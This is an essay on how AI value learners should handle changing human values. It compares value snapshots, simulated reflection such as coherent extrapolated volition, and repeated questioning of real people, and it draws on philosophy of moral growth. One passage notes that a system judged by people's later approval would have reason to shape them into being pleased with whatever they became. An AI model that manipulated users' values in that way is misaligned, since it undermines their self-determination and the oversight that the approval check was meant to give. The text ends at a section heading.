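# Leaving moral growth to real human deliberation instead of simulated reflection

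## Value snapshots, simulated reflection and asking people again

A value learner is an AI system that builds a model of what people value and acts on it. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Nobody can write down everything that matters to people, with all the exceptions and trade-offs, in a form that a machine can follow. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes agents that instead learn their values interactively from their programmers, other people or their surroundings.

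People's values change, so the designers of a value learner must decide how it should respond. The system can model what people value now. This snapshot is fairly easy to check because the people it describes are around to object to it, but a powerful system that went on acting on it would hold the world to the values people had when it was taken. The system can instead use simulated reflection, which means computing what people would value after far more thought than they have ever given the matter. This leaves room for improvement, but it produces answers that no living person has reached. Or the system can take a snapshot, let people go on living and arguing, and ask them again later (re-elicitation), so that any growth happens in them and the system follows.

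### Why watching people is not enough

Suppose a woman plays chess with her son every evening and loses. She may want to win but play badly, or she may be a good player who wants him to win. An observer who knows either her skill or her goal can work out the other from her moves, but someone who knows neither learns nothing about either from them.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proved a general version of this with a co-author. If *R* is what a person wants, *p* is the way she turns wants into actions, and π is her behaviour, then an observer sees only π = *p*(*R*). A perfectly competent planner pursuing *R* produces the same π as a perfectly perverse planner pursuing −*R*, and many other pairs also fit. Armstrong explained in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart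 Armstrong* (2019), that nobody can infer preferences from behaviour without assuming something about rationality, or rationality without assuming something about preferences. More data does not help, because each new observation fits all these pairs equally well. Favouring simple explanations does not help either, because the perverse pair is about as simple as the competent one.

Asking people what they want only partly avoids the problem, because people lie in court, in politics and in social settings. Someone therefore has to assume where preferences are found, and Armstrong openly assumes that they are in the mental models people use to compare outcomes. When someone knowingly lies about what they want, Armstrong counts what they are picturing rather than what they say.

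### Armstrong's construction, step by step

The aim is to construct a utility function, *U*(*H*,*t*), for one person, *H*, at a time *t*. The function assigns every possible world a number, with higher numbers for better worlds.

The basic input is the *partial preference*. For example, someone going to the cinema might want a friend to come. Her mental model contains only the film, herself and the friend, who is either there or not. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that such a judgement is narrow but valid. It compares two situations that differ in one respect, and it doesn't imply a general rule for her life.

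People have very few such models in mind at any moment. Armstrong's post *One-step hypothetical preferences* uses him as an example. While he is writing, he is thinking about how to explain himself, not about his political beliefs or taste in music, but a question would bring those to mind. So the construction fills out the person's preferences with the answers she would give to a very large number of questions, most of which nobody will ever ask her.

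The questions have to be short. A *one-step hypothetical* may ask a person to imagine that she and her family live in space, but it may not include a long description that could sway her, and it may not put her in an unusual state of mind. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, explained the reason for this restriction. Almost everyone approves of a pleasant ten-minute conversation with somebody who disagrees, and most people disapprove of brainwashing, but a conversation with a persuasive enough partner could be brainwashing. The restriction also has to cover conditional preferences. Many people hold something like "if I hear a convincing argument for X, I want to prefer X", and a system that honoured this without limit would allow long arguments again. Armstrong accepts such preferences only where a short stream of information, unlikely to manipulate the person, would satisfy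 the condition.

In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) considered a person's attitude to a violin. He thought a real questioner would get one answer, or maybe two, before the questions changed the attitude and tainted later answers. A reader of the post asked whether the earlier answers might be the tainted ones. Much of the dispute between snapshots and reflection is about which of these answers is authentic. If it is the unprompted one, a value learner should record it early, before thinking contaminates it. But a system that stops after one question could miss the person's considered answer, which may be the authentic one.

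Each partial preference also gets a weight that reflects how strongly the person holds it compared with her others. Preferences about very unfamiliar situations get less weight, however certain she feels, because the concepts she is using may no longer fit. The system then groups similar preferences and generalizes them. For example, it has to turn a fear of one particular alley into a preference about violence before it can use that fear to rank worlds without alleys.

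Then comes the combining. By default the system adds up preferences about the world, each multiplied by its weight:

*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

At this point contradictions mostly become compromises, because few human preferences are exact opposites. For preferences about oneself, such as wanting to be honest or brave, Armstrong suggests using a smoothed version of the minimum because he thinks they are more fragile. Suppose one life scores 10 for honesty and 0 for courage, and another scores 4 for each. Adding the scores favours the first life, by 10 to 8, but taking the minimum favours the second, by 4 to 0. The minimum therefore protects a person from losing one part of her character for the sake of another.

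Meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have, then adjust the result. A woman who wants to be more generous has a meta-preference that gives her generous impulses more weight. Someone who wants to be thin but also wants the cake in front of him usually has a meta-preference for the long-term wish, which gives that wish more weight without removing his desire for the cake. Meta-preferences are ordered so that each refers only to those below it, and a vague one need not overrule a strong attachment. Some concern the method itself. For example, a philosopher might want the procedure to favour simplicity, and within limits it will.

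Armstrong wants to end up with a utility function mainly because it is stable. His example for the Future of Life Institute is a diner who swaps chocolate mousse for cherry pie and cherry pie for maple pie, and who would swap back to mousse if the cycle did not look ridiculous. What the diner eats depends on the order of the offers. Armstrong expects such pressures to push people's preferences towards consistency anyway, and he would rather choose a decent consistent version at the start than leave the outcome to chance. That is a reasonable answer to one danger, but the same stability exposes the function to the charge of fixing present values in place. Armstrong did list the wish for moral growth among the problems that the construction leaves open.

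### Constructed, and as good as its owner

Armstrong says the system constructs this function rather than discovering it. Somebody had to decide that preferences are found in mental models, that questions should be short, and that honesty and courage combine differently from wealth and health. Other defensible choices would have produced a different function. On some versions of moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, there is a correct answer. But he finds that none of them provides a working method for reaching it, and he thinks it dangerous to build a machine on the assumption that one exists. He aims for an adequate result, and as a test he proposes that the whole approach is wrong if a small change in the procedure would lead to disaster.

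This also explains his distrust of *reflective equilibrium*, the state in which a person's preferences agree with her views about them. Philosophers often treat it as the goal of moral thinking. Armstrong objects that it is only a local condition, which depends on whether her preferences and her views about them agree, not on how far they have moved from where she started. He told the Future of Life Institute that a person could wander "arbitrarily far in preference space" before reaching it. Very simple preferences meet the condition most easily, so the search for equilibrium tends to throw away detail. His own procedure is a bounded idealization, which corrects the person's preferences a little and keeps them close to the originals.

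The drawback is that a bigot's function will be bigoted. The procedure removes mistakes of fact. If a man wants to marry someone because he wrongly believes the marriage will make him happy and respected, the system keeps his wish for happiness and respect and steers him away from the marriage. Similarly, a man who dislikes foreigners because of a false belief about crime would lose that part of his dislike. Any dislike that doesn't depend on a false belief would remain unless his own meta-preferences reduced it, and he may have none that do. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, raise this objection to the whole practice of aligning AI with human preferences, pointing out that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. Armstrong's partial reply is that combining many people's functions is a separate job, during which one could remove the wish to harm others. But whoever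 does this needs a standard for what to remove, and the bigot's snapshot does not contain one.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic reply from a fellow researcher, warns that people's meta-preferences, meaning what they say about how to reason over their values, would often be disastrous if a machine carried them out. The reply also objects that the scheme is mostly a list of hand-designed parts, in a field where large models and computing power have tended to do better. Better engineering may resolve the second objection, but the first would apply even if the scheme were implemented perfectly.

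Armstrong himself identifies a deeper limit. He calls human values contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and he considers only the last of these really hard. He asks his interviewer to imagine a subspecies bred to be slaves, who do not much enjoy slavery but want it very strongly. Ordinary objections to slavery assume coercion, which is absent here. Most people have never considered the case, so they have no existing preference about it and would make up an answer on the spot. By 2022 Armstrong had moved on to this difficulty, which he called concept extrapolation, the problem of how to extend a concept beyond the cases that shaped it. A car in an unusual colour is obviously still a car. But after a radical change in how one describes the world, it can be really unclear what to do, he said on another podcast, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022).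 A powerful AI could bring about many situations of that kind, in which a snapshot of people's values would provide little guidance.

### Computing what people would think later

The main rival approach, generally called indirect normativity, treats the present person as a starting point. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

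The best-known version of simulated reflection is coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky (2004) introduces it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but defeat his purpose, so Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B. He then applies the idea to humanity, arguing that an AI should act on what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if we had also matured further together.

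Each condition serves a different purpose. Knowing more leads Fred to the right box. Thinking faster represents having more time and intelligence, as when another week's thought would show someone an easier way to reach a banana. The condition about the people we wish to be covers cases such as Fred's hatred of a man named Steve. Fred has decided to kill Steve and has talked himself into a noble reason, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would look back in horror if he hated less. His volition is therefore for Steve to live. Yudkowsky includes maturing together because people's values grow through contact with others, and he wants to avoid predicting who someone would become "alone in a padded cell".

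Yudkowsky also proposes three rough measures of how far to trust such a prediction. *Spread* is the degree to which it could come out differently. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person: at short distance she would agree as soon as she heard it, at medium distance she would need long education and argument, and at long distance she would find it blankly incomprehensible. A distant prediction should be able to stop things much more easily than it can start them. If unimaginably advanced descendants would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today can follow, that is a reason to keep people from destroying the world's cheesecakes, and a poor reason to fill their lives with them. (Later in the same essay he demotes these rules about influence to an optional extra, because they might make a bad first design too hard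 to replace.)

Unlike a snapshot, the proposal offers a way to find out that some accepted practice is a crime. Yudkowsky recalls segregated buses and asks what present habit later generations will see the same way. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. He wants the AI to predict moral growth far enough ahead to reach the point where people recognize such a practice with horror, and then to act on that recognition now.

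That makes the result hard to check. Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and return a single yes or no. But a present-day judge might veto a good future for being strange, just as an American of 1800, if shown the America of 2000, would have recoiled from much of it. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Yudkowsky leaves open whether the design needs a judge.

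Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, tried to make the idea exact. According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, one first makes a mathematical model of a single human brain, then specifies an environment in which that brain would spend centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. *U* is defined as whatever utility function the brain comes up with. The definition is precise even if nobody runs the computation, just as "the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰" picks out one number that nobody can work out exactly. The AI's job is to estimate *U* and act on the estimate. In the abstract to *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) said that he did not think this was an adequate solution, only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that does not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

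Christiano's design requires less agreement about ethics than Armstrong's does, because the reflecting brain can settle what morality is as part of its work. One participant in the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* liked it for that reason. The design also puts a lot of trust in one mind and its surroundings. Armstrong calls such schemes "indirect proxies", and described them to the Future of Life Institute as putting the philosopher Nick Bostrom in a room for 500 years and hoping. He suspects that a mind left thinking for so long may wander.

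### Real or simulated, short or long

Armstrong's short questions and Christiano's simulated centuries differ both in whether actual people do the thinking and in how long it lasts, and these two differences are easy to confuse. The example of Fred and the diamond shows that simulated thinking can also be very short, since the AI predicts what Fred would say if he knew one more fact.

| | Short | Long |
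|---|---|---|
| **Real people deliberate** | Single snapshot, where the system asks | The long reflection; re-elicitation, as a chain of short steps |
| **A computation stands in for them** | Single snapshot, where the system predicts the answer | Coherent extrapolated volition; Christiano's reflecting brain |

The single snapshot appears twice because Armstrong's function depends on far more questions than anyone could ask. In practice, a system would ask the person some of them and predict her answers to the rest. Any one of these predictions could be checked by asking her the question and comparing her answer, but nobody could check in this way what a simulated philosopher concludes after four hundred years.

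Actual people would carry out the *long reflection*. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed that humanity, once it is safe from catastrophe, should spend a long time working out what is worth pursuing before it does anything irreversible. The proposal depends heavily on that safety. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* argues that if nobody is about to destroy the world with artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in every area), humanity can do as much science and weighing of options as it needs before committing itself. Yudkowsky's and Christiano's proposals also involve long reflection, but here the people who deliberate live with the conclusions and can tell one another when something has gone wrong.

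Yudkowsky's proposal also leaves some decisions to real people. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, he wants the AI to keep options open and wait for people to decide, and he expects people to take over by direct vote as they grow wiser. The extent of simulation in his design therefore depends on how much of human moral development a machine can predict.

Re-elicitation takes repeated value snapshots over a period as long as the long reflection. The system models people's values at one date and acts on that model, then asks people again some years later and replaces the old model with a new one. The long reflection postpones large commitments until people have finished thinking, but a system that re-elicits values makes small commitments at every stage. What it does between rounds becomes part of the world in which people next think about their values.

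If each update moves people's values by at most some distance *d*, then *n* updates can move them by as much as *n* × *d*, and nothing in the procedure keeps the last snapshot near the first. Moral change since 1800 went roughly this way. Nobody alive in 1800 had to approve of the values of 2000, and most of the changes in between had the support of many of the people living through them. A society could also arrive at terrible values through a series of small changes that people agreed to at the time.

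Real people also only partly meet Yudkowsky's conditions. Over thirty years they learn more and argue with each other, but they do not think any faster, and some become worse by the standards they held earlier. Can a chain of snapshots of such people's values replace long idealized reflection?

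## What separates moral growth from learning, drift and manipulation

A chain of value snapshots shows that people's answers have changed, but it can replace long idealized reflection only if some of those changes are improvements. Judging whether they are requires a standard. Moral growth is therefore a change in someone's values that counts as an improvement by some stated standard, and most of the difficulty is in finding that standard.

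Suppose a value learner asks a thirty-year-old pig farmer whether it matters how his animals live, and he says no. When it asks him again at fifty, he says it matters a great deal. Assume he means both answers and the difference isn't just day-to-day variation. Several quite different histories could explain the change.

He may have learned a fact. He always hated to see a dog mistreated, because dogs suffer, and then a vet convinced him that pigs suffer in much the same way. His values stayed the same, but he now sees that they apply to pigs too.

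His values may have drifted. He sold the farm and moved to town, and over the years his opinion moved closer to his new neighbours'. He can't say why he holds it, and in a different town it would have moved the other way.

Or he may have adapted to his circumstances. Dealers stopped buying pigs raised in crates, so he had to give up the crates, and after a while he no longer wanted them. If dealers started buying those pigs again, he would want the crates back.

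Perhaps a company that sells expensive feed for free-range pigs manipulated him. It found out what made him feel guilty and lonely, and sent him messages about it until he gave in.

Or he may have grown morally. He had always known that pigs suffer but had never thought their suffering mattered. Then he spent a winter nursing a sick sow in his kitchen, argued about it with his brother, and came to think that it did.

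The value learner receives the same two answers each time. The last story also looks better to people who agree with its conclusion. If the farmer had started by caring about pigs and stopped after an equally thoughtful winter, many people who call the original story growth would call this one a decline.

### Better informed or simply different

Philosophers and AI alignment researchers usually sort such cases by separating changes that make a person better informed from changes in what she ultimately cares about. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept that an AI can sometimes serve a person's *informed preferences*, meaning what she would want if she knew more. This works if she has underlying preferences and is still discovering what they are or what they imply. They think an AI might even be able to account for reflection by modeling her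 as a reasoner with limited time and inferring what she would come to want if she thought harder.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues contrast this with genuine value change, which happens through drift, through some transformation, or because a person sets out to change, as when somebody practises an art form to come to appreciate it. They see no sense in which the later preferences are more informed or more rational than the earlier ones. Adaptation raises the same problem. They cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who wrote about how people's preferences adjust to what is available to them, including under oppression. A woman whose family would never let her study may sincerely say that she doesn't want to, and an AI that satisfies this preference helps to keep her from studying.

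If moral growth just meant becoming better informed, a sufficiently capable system could predict a person's later moral views from her present values and the relevant facts. Asking her again in ten years would only check the prediction. But if some moral growth changes a person's values, her present values do not determine the views she will come to hold.

### Armstrong's substitutes for growth

Armstrong expects human values to become stable before long, but he recognizes that many people see moral growth as part of who they are. He also mentions Bostrom's scenario in which people hand over one mental task after another to algorithms until nothing of the people remains, though the algorithms still satisfy their preferences. So he asks whether the wish for moral growth can survive once values are stable, without growth becoming a random walk.

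In a random walk, each step is as likely to go one way as another. After *n* steps of length *d*, a walker is typically about *d*√*n* from where she started, so a hundred one-metre steps take her about ten metres in no particular direction. Values that changed like this would eventually move a long way, and nobody would have a reason to prefer the resulting values.

Armstrong first looks for changes that resemble moral growth but leave people's ultimate values the same, such as gaining skill, power or knowledge. Some factual learning will look like moral learning, because people don't sharply separate means from ends. His example is someone who wants to be an anarchist only if anarchism produces the most human flourishing. If the evidence favours anarchism, her friends will think her values have changed, but she is applying a value she already held. The farmer who listened to the vet was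 also applying an existing value.

A society can also improve without any of its members changing, if it gives everyone's preferences roughly equal weight. If a slave society that had only ever consulted the owners began to count the enslaved too, it would probably end slavery, even if no owner had a change of heart. That would be enormous progress, but it isn't guaranteed, because the preferences of a large majority that gained a little from mistreating a few people could still outweigh those of the few. Somebody would also have to decide to include the enslaved, and that decision would be a moral advance that adding up preferences could not have produced.

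Armstrong's remaining substitute is exchange. A person might take a public relations job with an anarchist party and promote its values for pay. Or he might agree to make his own values somewhat more anarchist if the party moves its values towards his. In the second case his values do change, but as part of a bargain he accepts because it serves the values he started with.

He acknowledges that these don't cover everything people mean by growth. He considers a slider that would make everyone's values a little less selfish each year, but says it feels like a cheat because we would already know what we were going to become and would merely be "taking the long route" there. Values could instead change freely within limits, but the designers would have to define those limits carefully to prevent random change. He concludes that they would probably have to build room for growth into the procedure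 deliberately, because the procedure is unlikely to produce it unaided.

Growth seems to need a direction, which a random walk lacks, but people also have to be able to revise that direction as they go. A man who decides to become less selfish, and does so over ten years, has grown by most people's standards, even though he, like someone using the slider, knew the outcome he wanted in advance. But he could have discovered along the way that some of what he called selfishness was self-respect, and kept it, whereas the slider would have removed it.

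### Asking the later self

The obvious judge of a change is the person who has been through it. At fifty, the farmer remembers how he thought at thirty and believes he was wrong, a comparison he could not have made when he was younger.

A successfully manipulated person also approves of the change. If the feed company manipulated the farmer skilfully, he is as pleased with his new opinion as he would be if he had reached it beside the sow. The woman who has adapted to life without education may be content too. Requiring the later self's approval rules out only changes that people regret, so it misses skilful manipulation. A system that was judged by this standard and could influence people would also have a reason to make them pleased with whatever they had become.

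The philosopher L. A. Paul has described a version of the problem that involves no manipulator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that she studies experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned without them and also change her core preferences. Her main example is having a child. A new mother who is glad she had one is judging by priorities that motherhood gave her. If she had stayed childless, she might have been just as glad, judging by the priorities she would have kept. Paul also imagines choosing whether to become a vampire. A contented vampire might sincerely recommend it, but the people it might kill would want to judge the change by something other than the vampire's contentment.

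A stricter standard would require that the person still approve of the change after learning how it came about. If the farmer found the company's file on his guilt and loneliness, he might well lose confidence in his new opinion, whereas remembering the sow would probably make him more confident. This standard is considerably better, but it still fails if the manipulator also makes him not mind being manipulated.

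### Asking the earlier self

The alternative is to judge a change by what the person already wanted to become before it began. A manipulator who arrives later cannot easily fake that earlier wish. Armstrong's construction already does this when it uses meta-preferences, such as a wish to be more generous.

But people are often wrong about what they should become. The encyclopedia retells a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit about a young Russian aristocrat with socialist ideals who will one day inherit a fortune. He fears that wealth will change him, and tells his wife to think of him as no longer existing if he loses his ideals. Many readers take his side. But a young fanatic could similarly tell his wife to consider him dead if he ever becomes tolerant of heretics. His earlier self rejects the change just as firmly, so by the standard, his tolerance would count as a loss.

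Could both selves have a say? Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who works on decision theory, proposes that people facing such choices should combine the values of their past, present and future selves. With two selves, the value of an outcome *o* is

*V*(*o*) = *a*₁*v*₁(*o*) + *a*₂*v*₂(*o*)

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the values that the earlier and later selves give it, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are their weights. Say the young Russian rates giving his fortune away at 10 and keeping it at 0, while his older self would rate giving it away at 1 and keeping it at 8. With equal weights, giving it away wins by 11 to 8. If the older self counts double, keeping it wins by 16 to 12. The weights decide the matter, and choosing them means deciding how far to trust each self. At the extremes, a weight of zero for one self just hands the decision to the other.

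The numbers also depend on the two men's ratings being on the same scale. Pettigrew has suggested a way to match such scales, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is still an open question whether any such comparison succeeds. Paul objects that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves like other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly worry that adding up slices of a life ignores the unity that makes them one person's life.

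The earlier self may also not know enough to judge. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives Paul's example of the durian, a fruit that people tell you smells of dead rats and that you will either love or despise, but you can't tell from this which it will be. Elizabeth Harman disagrees about parenthood, pointing out that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some idea of what it is like. Paul replies that such a person may have had her transformation earlier. Other critics imagine a mystery box that pleases everyone who looks inside, so that it is rational to look without knowing what the experience will be like. That seems right for the box, but a cult whose members were all delighted with it could offer a newcomer the same evidence.

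Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, raises a deeper objection in *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018), arguing that approving of a value cannot be how one first acquires it. If I ask whether one of my values is worth having, I will use that value to answer. I could set it aside and ask whether a person with only my other values should hold it, but I am not that person, so the answer doesn't settle what I should do. And if I conclude that I ought to value something I don't yet value, that conclusion doesn't by itself make me value it.

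A person can work on herself, as when someone who cares about her health joins a gym in the hope that she will come to like exercise. Callard calls this *self-cultivation*, and adapts an argument by Galen Strawson to show why it cannot account for new values. If the new value follows from her old ones, as the liking for exercise follows from the concern for health, she is working out what she already valued. If it doesn't follow, it reached her by accident or through someone else's influence, and she didn't bring it about. Supposing that she acquired the underlying value earlier only raises the same question about that earlier time, and this can't be repeated forever because her life had a beginning.

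Callard's answer is *aspiration*, in which a person works towards a value that she grasps only partly. A student may take a music class because she suspects there is something in the music that she can't hear yet. She relies on teachers who already love it, practises without quite knowing what "right" would sound like, and sometimes pretends to enjoy it more than she does. On Callard's account, the student's present hopes cause these efforts, and the later self she is trying to become only sets the standard for whether they succeed. The account therefore doesn't require the future to cause the past.

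Callard compares this to a crew rebuilding their boat at sea. They can never step off and start again, but they may still turn a rowing boat into a warship. In the abstract of *Proleptic Reasons*, where she develops the same idea, she rejects some philosophers' view that everything a person has reason to do can be reached by rational extrapolation from her current desires. Her reason, which bears directly on simulated reflection, is that learning a new value is not a way of satisfying the values one already has. If she is right, some genuine value change is a kind of learning, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are too quick to say that it cannot make anyone's preferences more rational. Her argument still leaves room for prediction. A friend might correctly forecast that the student will love Bach in ten years without being able to derive that love from anything she values today.

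*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical review of Callard's book, agrees that aspiration is real but finds her account "more baffling than enlightening", partly because her aspirants seem to respect their pursuits without wanting to do them. Perhaps the student is just curious about music and already likes some of it, so ordinary desire can get her to the class. This would weaken the case for a special kind of reason, but it would not show that she could have worked out in advance what she learned there.

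Moral growth requires more than aspiration. Aspiration explains how a new value can be a person's own, but not whether the value was worth acquiring. A gang recruit, for example, can aspire to the ruthlessness of older members and acquire it through mentors, practice and a good deal of pretending. He does the work himself and succeeds by the standard of the man he wants to become.

### Judging how the change happened

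Since neither self is a reliable judge, one might look at the process of change instead. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the AI researcher Nora Ammann argues that some value changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones. She uses "legitimate" roughly as political philosophers do when they ask whether a government came to power properly, rather than whether it governs well.

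Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it too. They end up with the same taste, but almost everyone would object only to how Elsa got hers. Ammann thinks the main difference is self-determination. Daniel directed the process and could have slowed it, stopped it or changed course, while the cult made that very hard for Elsa.

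A third person, Finley, watches jazz videos because an online service keeps recommending them, and becomes obsessed with jazz within weeks. Nobody forced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to learn anything either, and the service chose the videos largely to make money. Ammann leaves this case undecided. Much ordinary influence is more like Finley's case than Daniel's or Elsa's. Children, for example, choose very little of their moral education, and few people would call all of it illegitimate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also note that how to draw the line is far from obvious.

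This standard works well for the farmer and the feed company, but it doesn't help with a man who freely chooses to spend his evenings reading until he hates foreigners. Nobody manipulated him, and he could have stopped at any time, but his values got worse. Legitimacy can also rule out changes that most people would welcome. Ammann accepts that it would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, unless people had some way to back out. She would rather lose such opportunities than abandon the standard and allow everything that giving it up would permit.

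### Progress as solving problems

The reader of hateful books lacks any sign that his new values put something right. Philip Kitcher, a pragmatist philosopher, builds his theory of moral progress on the idea of putting something right. He describes moral progress as progress *from* rather than progress *to*, meaning that people improve their morality by overcoming problems in their present situation and don't need to know of any final destination. Similarly, doctors can tell that a cure for a disease is an advance without knowing what perfect health would be.

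Kitcher's main cases are the abolition of slavery, the opening of opportunities to women and the growing acceptance of same-sex love. In each, one problem was exclusion, where those with power ignored people's complaints. Another was false consciousness, where people had accepted their position so fully that they no longer complained. This is adaptation again, and because of it Kitcher cannot simply count complaints. He proposes as the standard an ideal conversation that includes everyone the practice affects, draws on accurate information and looks for an outcome they can all live with. He thinks past progress would have been faster and less haphazard if people had followed such a method.

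The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi holds a related view. According to Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, Jaeggi identifies progress with change that comes about through learning and solving problems, because she wants to condemn practices such as slavery without assuming that one's own culture is the end point of history.

This answers Armstrong's question better than his slider did. If each change has to fix a recognized problem, the sequence is not a random walk, and nobody has to choose in advance where it ends. It could still go in circles, with each solution bringing back an older problem, but people who recorded why they had abandoned a practice would have a good chance of noticing.

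The weak point in Kitcher's account is the word "problem". Escapes were a problem for slaveholders, but solving it would not have been moral progress. Kitcher can reply that the enslaved would never accept that solution in a conversation that included them. But someone must decide who is included. The farmer's pigs cannot take part, so a human would have to speak for them, and the farmer changed his mind about whether they deserve a spokesman.

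Even so, these standards can be combined into a usable definition. A change in values is moral growth if it remedies a problem that would be recognized in a fair hearing of those affected, if the people who change take part in the process and could turn back, and if they still approve of the change once they know how it happened. On this definition, neither the feed company's customer nor the man who hates foreigners has grown. The farmer who listened to the vet has learned something important, but his values haven't changed. The one who nursed the sow has grown, provided that pigs are included in the hearing. Nobody could establish any of this from his two answers alone, so a value learner using the definition would also need to know what happened to him in between.

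### Whether it matters who deliberates

People who agree that the farmer has improved may still disagree about what makes his new view better. For a *moral realist*, growth means getting closer to the moral facts. On this view, the farmer grew because the suffering of pigs counts, and already counted when he was thirty. A *moral constructivist* thinks a moral answer is right because a suitable process of reasoning leads to it, so the farmer grew if such a process would produce or support his change.

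Kitcher rejects the realist account of progress and thinks people invented ethics to solve the problems of living together. Rottschaefer (2012), in *The Moral Realism of Pragmatic Naturalism*, accepts much of what Kitcher says about how progress happens but argues that realism is needed to explain why it works. If people keep finding that some arrangements solve their problems and others fail, perhaps something about the world makes this so. A constructivist can answer that facts about what people need and can tolerate are enough to explain this. The disagreement is then partly about whether such facts already count as moral.

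For a moral realist, it doesn't matter in itself who does the thinking. If a simulated philosopher reaches the moral truth sooner than living people do, her conclusion is no less true. Even Armstrong's slider would be legitimate if its designers had somehow set it to the right destination. A realist may still want living people to deliberate because she doubts that the simulation is reliable, or because she thinks people have a right to decide for themselves. But that right concerns how people should be treated, and it doesn't make their conclusions correct.

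A constructivist may or may not think it matters whether the deliberation actually happens. Some constructivists hold that the right answer is the one people *would* reach under ideal conditions. Christiano's definition of *U*, which refers to what the reflecting brain would conclude, has this form. On this view, an accurate simulation is as good as real deliberation. Other constructivists could hold that people have to do the reasoning themselves. In an election, for example, the winner takes office because people voted, even if a perfect opinion poll had already predicted the result. If moral answers get their authority in a similar way, a conclusion would have authority only once humanity had reached it, even if someone had predicted it flawlessly.

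This second version gives the strongest reason to leave moral growth to living people, but it is also harder to defend. People have reached terrible conclusions through real deliberation, sometimes after long and careful discussion. So its defender has to add conditions, for instance that nobody was afraid to speak, that everyone affected took part and that they had the facts right. Real discussions rarely meet all of these. The more conditions she adds, the closer she comes to saying that the right answer is the one people would have reached in a better discussion, and a simulation could in principle supply that answer.

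## How repeated questioning of real people updates a value learner

Real deliberation can guide a value learner only if the learner finds out what people have concluded. For example, a transplant service might use software to rank the waiting patients whenever a kidney becomes available. The service picks some members of the public, asks them in a long series of cases which of two patients should come first, and builds a model of their values from the answers. The software ranks patients by that model for the next five years. Then the service asks again, updates the model and uses it for another five years. The service's choices at each step determine which changes in people's values it can notice and how soon it responds.

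### Whom to ask, what to ask and how often

The service can go back to the same people each time or draw a fresh sample. Suppose 40% of one sample favour the younger patient in 2025, and 40% of a new sample do so in 2030. Perhaps nobody changed their mind, or perhaps a tenth of the population switched each way. The service can tell these apart only by asking the same people both times. Those people can also explain what happened to them in between.

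But a fixed panel gets smaller and older. The people who stay may differ from those who drop out, and nobody who was a child in 2025 joins. The members also stop being typical, because most people have not spent hours deciding who should get a kidney. Armstrong thought even one or two questions about a violin could change someone's attitude to it, and a panel member might answer hundreds of questions. The service should probably keep a panel and also question some newcomers each time. If the two groups gave very different answers, it would have reason to suspect that dropout or the questions had changed the panel.

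The service can't ask about every possible pair of patients either. With *active learning*, the software uses earlier answers to choose each new question, typically picking cases where its prediction of the person's answer is least certain. This requires far fewer questions if people answer consistently, but if they don't, the software may use its questions on cases that the person would decide differently tomorrow. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the method's usefulness depends partly on what its designers assume about people's moral preferences, and advises them to consider how much the answers are likely to vary.

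Armstrong also describes a trade-off in choosing how long a period each snapshot covers. A short period captures passing urges, while a long one gives a person's values time to drift or be manipulated. For a few weeks after her father dies waiting for a kidney, a woman may care about little except how long each patient has waited. A snapshot from those weeks would record this as her settled view. If the service averaged her answers over five years instead, her grief would count for less, but the average might mix two different outlooks and match neither of them.

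The gap between snapshots matters too. If the service asks again after two weeks, many people will remember what they said and few will have had any reason to change. If it waits thirty years, it may spend much of that time acting on values that people have given up. The right gap also depends on how easily the service can undo what it does, since it can rewrite its ranking rules the next month but can't take back a kidney once a patient has received it.

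Armstrong suggests involving the person in building the model, partly because people tend to reject values when a machine tells them those values are theirs. The AI could make a first version and refine it with the person. The transplant service might show a participant that she put parents first in some cases but in others ignored whether patients had children, and ask whether she meant to. Her reply would probably be more considered than her original answers, but the conversation would also have partly shaped it, which Armstrong's short questions were supposed to prevent.

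### Whether new answers should replace old ones

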